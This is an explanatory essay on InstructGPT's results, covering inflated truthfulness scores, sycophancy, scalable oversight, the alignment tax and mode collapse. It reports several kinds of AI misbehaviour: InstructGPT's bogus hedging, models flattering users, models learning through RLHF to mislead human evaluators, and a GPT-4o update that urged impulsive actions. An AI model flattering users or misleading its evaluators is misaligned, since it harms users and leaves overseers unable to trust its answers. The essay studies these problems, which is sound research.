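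The larger claim probably came from TruthfulQA's automatic judge, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human ratings. By this measure, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 25% for the largest GPT-3 to 69% for the largest InstructGPT. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the gain shrank to seven points, from 24% to 31%. That reply counts as truthful but uninformative, and one PPO model with 6 billion parameters scored 93% for truthfulness but only 19% for truthfulness and informativeness together.

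Evans, Lin and Hilton, who created TruthfulQA, explained in February 2022 why the automatic judge scored InstructGPT too highly. The judge had agreed with human raters about 90% of the time on other families of models. But hedged answers in its training data had tended to be truthful, and InstructGPT hedged a lot. Some of the hedges were bogus, such as saying that a claim is hard to assess because it depends on several factors, when those factors don't make it hard to assess. InstructGPT's long answers also mentioned relevant facts without asserting them, which raised their scores for informativeness. People who rated a random sample of the answers gave them lower scores.

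In their acknowledgments, Ouyang and colleagues thank Evans and Lin for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. They seem to have missed the introduction when making the correction, but they changed "about twice as often" to "more often" in the version they published at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

### Socks and pumpkins

The paper gives two examples of the hedging. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate the model's mistakes but did not select among its outputs.

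When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered that there was no clear answer but many theories, and that some experts believed a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The guidelines for the final evaluations warned against almost exactly this kind of response. Under them, a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should refute the premise and not reply, "It's not totally clear".

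The other prompt is about what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density and the pumpkin's material before suggesting that the pumpkin might be knocked over, cracked or obliterated.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model failed to reject false premises because few training prompts contained them. They think the hedging came partly from their instructions to labelers to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting what you don't know. Labelers may have favored answers that sounded cautious, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. If so, it had the same flaw as TruthfulQA's automatic judge, another version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings, which also came to treat cautious wording as a sign of quality. The researchers thought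 that having people search for such failures and adding them to the training data could greatly reduce both problems.

GPT-3 gave worse answers, describing socks as tasting of enlightenment and a pumpkin as a strong magnet. A labeler could reasonably prefer both of InstructGPT's answers, and each would count as a win even though neither was good.

### When people approve of worse answers

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, is more serious than excessive hedging, which is fairly harmless. Human feedback is an obvious possible cause. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant. They labeled the answers with features, including whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model that predicted people's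 choices from those features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new comparisons, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. People tended to prefer answers that matched their beliefs.

People can also approve of answers because they fail to notice the errors. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on question answering and programming with an imperfect reward. The models learned to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The researchers then tried a reward based only on correctness. A program, for example, earned it only by passing every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, this reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, and evaluators who weren't convinced tended to mark themselves as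 unsure.

Relying on users' own judgments can also go wrong, even though users know what they meant. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later it started withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

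OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the company changed several things at once, its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It is clearer that the tests before launch failed. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' judgment. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

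InstructGPT's labelers were reading strangers' prompts, so they had less reason than these users to enjoy being agreed with. Using third-party judges makes it harder to know what the user wanted, but it may offer some protection against flattery.

More recent measurements suggest that users reward accuracy less than one might expect. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, the model's accuracy was 82% with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, 60% with no special instructions and 9% with instructions to agree and validate. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. The accuracy-first version received lower ratings for respectfulness and satisfaction than the others.

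The most flattering version earned no higher ratings than the default, and the quality of people's final emails did not differ detectably. Participants never rated the TruthfulQA answers, so they may have been reacting to the accuracy-first version's manner. The study shows that approval can be a poor guide to which assistant is more reliable, but it doesn't show that people dislike accurate answers.

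### How much to blame the rankings

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy preference training causes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three datasets of human comparisons, including Anthropic's, and finds that preferred answers are only somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones. The two answers are often equally validating, and the largest differences tend to occur where agreement is appropriate. This evidence suggests that rankings reward unwarranted agreement in some circumstances but do not teach flattery in general.

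Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) go further in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three openly documented models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After SFT, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models were trained with DPO or a related method, whereas InstructGPT used PPO. SFT data can also reflect earlier preference training. For example, OpenAI now uses example answers written by people or by existing models, and an existing model may pass on sycophancy it learned from human ratings.

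Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%. Its lead, on a logarithmic scale, is log(80/10), or 2.1. A user suggests the wrong answer, and the probabilities become 50% and 40%, a lead of 0.2. The model has moved a long way without changing its answer, while a less certain model would have switched after a much smaller push. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured both the initial lead and the push in 13 models, and found two behaviors with different origins:

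- Base models already defer to a claim in the prompt, and a professor's claim moves them more than an unreliable person's.
- Giving up a stated answer when the user objects is largely absent from base models and appears in every model with further training, including those with only SFT. If the objection names another answer, most of these models abandon firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

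This makes it hard to attribute sycophancy in general to InstructGPT's rankings, but they remain a plausible contributor, particularly in OpenAI's own models. Yao and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which OpenAI's base models barely agreed with users' opinions, if at all, while some later instruction-tuned models clearly did.

### Work that people cannot check

If people misjudge answers to ordinary questions, their approval seems a poor guide for training systems whose work they can't understand. Nobody can usefully rank two proofs they don't understand, and training on such rankings would reward whichever proof looks more convincing. InstructGPT largely avoided this problem because the researchers generally told labelers to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not directly face problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

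They reply that RLHF is a building block for methods in which people judge with help. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to AI assistants. OpenAI had already used RLHF to train a model that summarizes books by summarizing sections and then combining the summaries, which lets a person check one step without reading the whole book. These methods still need reliable human judgments, but on easier questions. Wen and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, because a model that learns to please a judge may also learn to mislead one about a small step. The InstructGPT experiments did not test assisted judging, so they do not answer the objection.

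Good behavior may also carry over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. Ouyang and colleagues saw hopeful signs of this. Very little of the training data involved code or languages other than English, yet InstructGPT often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about programs. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation.

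The evidence was thin, however, because the researchers picked the prompts to show the effect and did not measure how often it occurred. GPT-3 could answer the programming question about half the time. Asked in Swedish for a story about a frog, InstructGPT wrote mostly in English but called the frog a "groda", the Swedish word. The habit of attempting the task carried over, but that is far from showing that honesty would too.

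## The alignment tax

An alignment tax is anything a developer gives up by aligning a model instead of leaving it unaligned. Ouyang and colleagues looked mainly at lower scores on standard language benchmarks. They found losses, reversed most of them, and argued that a method with a tax this small could be widely adopted.

The idea is older than InstructGPT. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that aligning an advanced AI requires extra code and testing and rules out some shortcuts. He expected a careful project to take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every corner. Wiktionary traces the term "alignment tax" to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano used it to mean the competence he would give up by insisting on an AI that robustly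 tries to do what he wants.

Amanda Askell and colleagues measured the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) by testing models with and without a prompt that set up a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Among models fine-tuned on code, the prompt made small ones significantly worse but noticeably improved those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but changes in formatting affected scores much more.

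Jan Leike later distinguished three kinds of cost in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model.
- A development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, including computing, researchers' time and labelers' pay.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a base model and having one that is aligned enough to release.

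Leike suggested measuring the performance tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs to match an unaligned model's performance. If the aligned model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must write four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but only three of the four answers are extra, so by his definition it should be 30%.

### Money and time

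Training InstructGPT took much less computing than GPT-3's original training. The 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO-ptx took 60, which together are 1.8% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.

Those figures leave out people's time and experimental runs. Leike guessed that InstructGPT's total development cost was roughly 5% to 20% of GPT-3's. Most of that cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, so the percentage could be lower for larger models, although he thought companies would probably spend more on aligning an expensive model.

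The delay was greater. Leike wrote that the process took about nine months for GPT-3, and that reusing data and code later cut it to three. He did not expect such savings to continue forever. Once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need AI-assisted evaluation, and the infrastructure for that was still under development.

### What the models got worse at

Ordinary PPO lowered scores on several benchmarks, including these four:

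- SQuADv2 asks questions about a passage, some of which the passage doesn't answer.
- DROP asks questions that require reasoning over a passage, such as finding the second-largest age group in a city from a list of percentages.
- A French-to-English test from 2015 compares the model's translations with reference translations.
- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible of four continuations of a short description.

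The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included solved examples. HellaSwag scores are the share of correct choices, and the others measure overlap with reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
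| HellaSwag | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

PPO-ptx, which mixes GPT-3's original training data into PPO training, eliminated the performance decline on SQuADv2 and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It reversed about three quarters of the declines on DROP and translation.

PPO-ptx helped much less on DROP when the prompt contained no solved examples. GPT-3 scored 27.53, SFT 15.79, PPO 13.08 and PPO-ptx 15.23. Most of the loss was already present after SFT, and PPO-ptx recovered only about 15% of the points lost between GPT-3 and PPO.

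Some of this loss may come from a change in style. If the reference answer is "25 to 44", a model that replies "People aged 25 to 44 were second" is correct but scores only about 60 out of 100, because four of its seven words are not in the reference. The SFT model's results on DROP support this explanation, since it matched GPT-3 when given solved examples in the expected format. The PPO model still scored below GPT-3 with the examples, so it had probably lost some ability too.

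Training also improved some scores. On RTE, a test of judging whether a statement follows from a passage, accuracy with examples in the prompt rose from 61.4% for GPT-3 to 76.5% for PPO-ptx. Summarization scores rose too, but the paper lists the same figures for two datasets across all twelve models, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

### Why the old data helped

PPO trains the policy only on customers' prompts, and the reward doesn't measure whether the policy can still do other tasks. All tasks share the same parameters, so an update that improves the policy's stories can damage its translations. Mixing in GPT-3's training data penalizes this kind of forgetting, because predicting such varied text requires many of the skills that the benchmarks test.

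Strengthening the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to an earlier model, was less effective than mixing in pretraining data. The team tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, without pretraining data and with the penalty measuring distance from GPT-3. Even with the coefficient at 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so raising it keeps the policy from improving those answers but gives little direct protection to skills they rarely use.

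Repairing the losses by using eight old passages for every answer doubled the training time. With four passages, the model often became worse at predicting the old data as training went on. With 32, labelers' ratings improved in preliminary tests, but training took several times as long. The losses also returned when the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice the usual number of episodes. Its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

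Ouyang and colleagues warn that pretraining data can also make any undesirable behavior it contains more likely. Their TruthfulQA results may be an example. According to the automatic judge, the smallest GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 19% of the time, the smallest PPO model 52% and the smallest PPO-ptx model 29%. The judge scored hedged answers too highly, so the PPO model's advantage is probably exaggerated. But human raters found the smallest PPO-ptx model slightly worse than GPT-3. The researchers suggest filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data.

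### Would a cheap method spread?

Ouyang and colleagues argue that developers may not adopt alignment methods with a high tax, which would leave capable future systems unaligned. They found that RLHF has a low tax, which they call good news for its adoption.

Competition is the main reason to expect developers to avoid a high tax. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. He acknowledged that the products differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

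Developers might still pay a high tax if governments or industry agreements required all of them to. Christiano, as summarized on the EA Forum, distinguishes between finding ways to pay the tax, such as persuasion or coordination, and reducing it. InstructGPT is an attempt to reduce it.

The tax also matters less for systems that don't compete in a market. Leike gives the example of using AI for alignment research. If that work would normally cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

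The size of RLHF's alignment tax depends on the model and the test. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found "severe" taxes on small models, but their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better after RLHF when prompts contained no solved examples, and as well as before when prompts included them. The gains appeared on every benchmark they used except TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. They had collected their human feedback using 52-billion-parameter models, which may have favored the larger models.

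InstructGPT's results don't show the same benefit from size. With solved examples in the prompt, ordinary PPO lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's SQuADv2 score by 10.8 points and the 175-billion-parameter model's by 17.8. Translation scores fell by 9.7 and 13.4 points. Anthropic's benchmarks included neither test, and many of their questions listed the possible answers, which tended to help large models. The two teams also trained their models differently, so a larger model won't necessarily have a lower alignment tax.

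InstructGPT's alignment tax was low, but the alignment it achieved was limited. Customers wanted models that follow instructions, and the training produced models that did so even when the instructions were harmful. Refusals are more likely to drive customers away, and Leike notes that the labelers' preference for InstructGPT doesn't account for content restrictions.

Later work found a clearer trade-off in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues trained such models to refuse harmful requests, which made them safer but worse at reasoning. Training on short, direct refusals made the models safest but reduced their accuracy the most, while refusals that included reasoning reduced it less. The researchers applied this supervised training after the models had learned to reason, so a developer who combined the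 two kinds of training might lose less accuracy.

### Safety research or product development?

An alignment method that makes models more useful has a negative alignment tax, so companies have a commercial reason to adopt it. Leike thought InstructGPT's gain in usability was large, and Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy models without such training. Critics of RLHF worry that if the method makes AI more profitable, it may attract investment and bring dangerous systems sooner, leaving less time to make them safe.

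Christiano, an author of the InstructGPT paper, answered the critics in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was among the simplest plausible approaches to alignment. Researchers needed a working version, he said, before they could make progress on its harder problems, such as handling actions people can't evaluate. He also thought that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and later progress would have been more abrupt. He did not claim that every improvement in RLHF was progress on alignment.

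In the discussion of Christiano's post, critics pointed to ChatGPT, whose success had just shown how much commercial interest a chatbot could create. One objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the conversational format and easy public access mattered more, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

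InstructGPT's results give Christiano some support, since labelers preferred SFT to GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. However, this defends reinforcement learning better than it defends the whole project, because OpenAI's alignment researchers also produced the SFT models and the labelers' examples. Their work may have sped up deployment even if PPO contributed little. Christiano's argument about abrupt progress is harder to judge, because it depends on what AI companies and safety researchers would have done with the extra time.

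### Variety and confidence

Most of these benchmarks score one answer per question, so they can miss a loss of variety. The training objective gives a reason to expect one. Leaving aside the old data, the policy that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty is

π(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where r is the reward model's score and β is the penalty's coefficient. Suppose two answers start out equally probable and one scores 0.1 higher. The reward model predicts that labelers would choose it only about 52% of the time. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the policy at the optimum gives that answer e^5, or about 148, times as often as the other. Training may stop well before this point, but it pushes the policy toward turning slight preferences into near-certain choices.

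Training a model to imitate demonstrations can also narrow its choices. On Winogender's paired sentences, SFT lowered the average entropy from GPT-3's 0.735 bits to 0.503, meaning the model chose less evenly between the two sentences. PPO averaged 0.618, and PPO-ptx returned to GPT-3's level. Mixing in pretraining data seems to have restored the balance, though choices between two given sentences reveal little about how varied a model's own writing is.

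The loss of variety became a public topic in November 2022, when a researcher writing as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Mode collapse means that a model keeps producing the same few outputs. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Janus blamed RLHF until it became known that OpenAI had trained the model with FeedME instead.

In March 2023, Arthur Conmy and Beren Millidge tried the same kinds of prompts on the PPO-trained text-davinci-003. They reported in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* that they could not reproduce the original results, and that text-davinci-002 showed more collapse than the RLHF model. This shows that supervised fine-tuning can produce the behavior people had blamed on reinforcement learning, but the two models may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't rule out RLHF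 as a cause of mode collapse in general.

More recent tests on open models suggest that preference training makes a model's answers more alike. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped similar answers by overlapping word pairs. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Grouping them by meaning raised this to 79%, so the figure depends heavily on what counts as the same answer. With the word-pair method, the rate was 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for its instruction-tuned version.

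To find the cause, Liu measured the rate at three stages of another model's training. It was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. But Tulu-3, which went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, had a rate of only 0.5%. The effect of preference training therefore varies greatly with how it is done, and none of these comparisons isolates PPO. Repetition is also not always bad, since a model that knows the answer to a factual question should keep giving it.

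One way to detect a model's uncertainty is to sample several answers and see whether they disagree. If all ten agree, this method can't distinguish a reliable answer from a consistent mistake. When all the answers agreed, Liu found that the probabilities the model gave to individual tokens still carried a little information about which were correct. Given a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, these probabilities indicated less certainty in the wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

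Training can also distort a model's confidence without affecting its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the questions where it gives its answer a 70% probability. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions. The gap grew about tenfold, from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after training with PPO. This tax did not show up in the average scores on a set of exams, which were 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the RLHF model.

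Variety also matters when a system can make many attempts and a computer can check the results. Bai and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer outputs, so they tested their largest model with up to 100 attempts at each programming problem. The RLHF version solved more problems than the base version at every number of attempts, with the best sampling settings for each. Giving the base model a good prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

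Researchers have since found a possible loss of this kind in reasoning models. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given many. The following month, researchers at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* that much longer training on more varied tasks could produce solutions that the base model did not find, however many attempts the researchers allowed it. So the loss of variety seems to depend on how developers train a model, and a test that allows only one attempt would not detect it.
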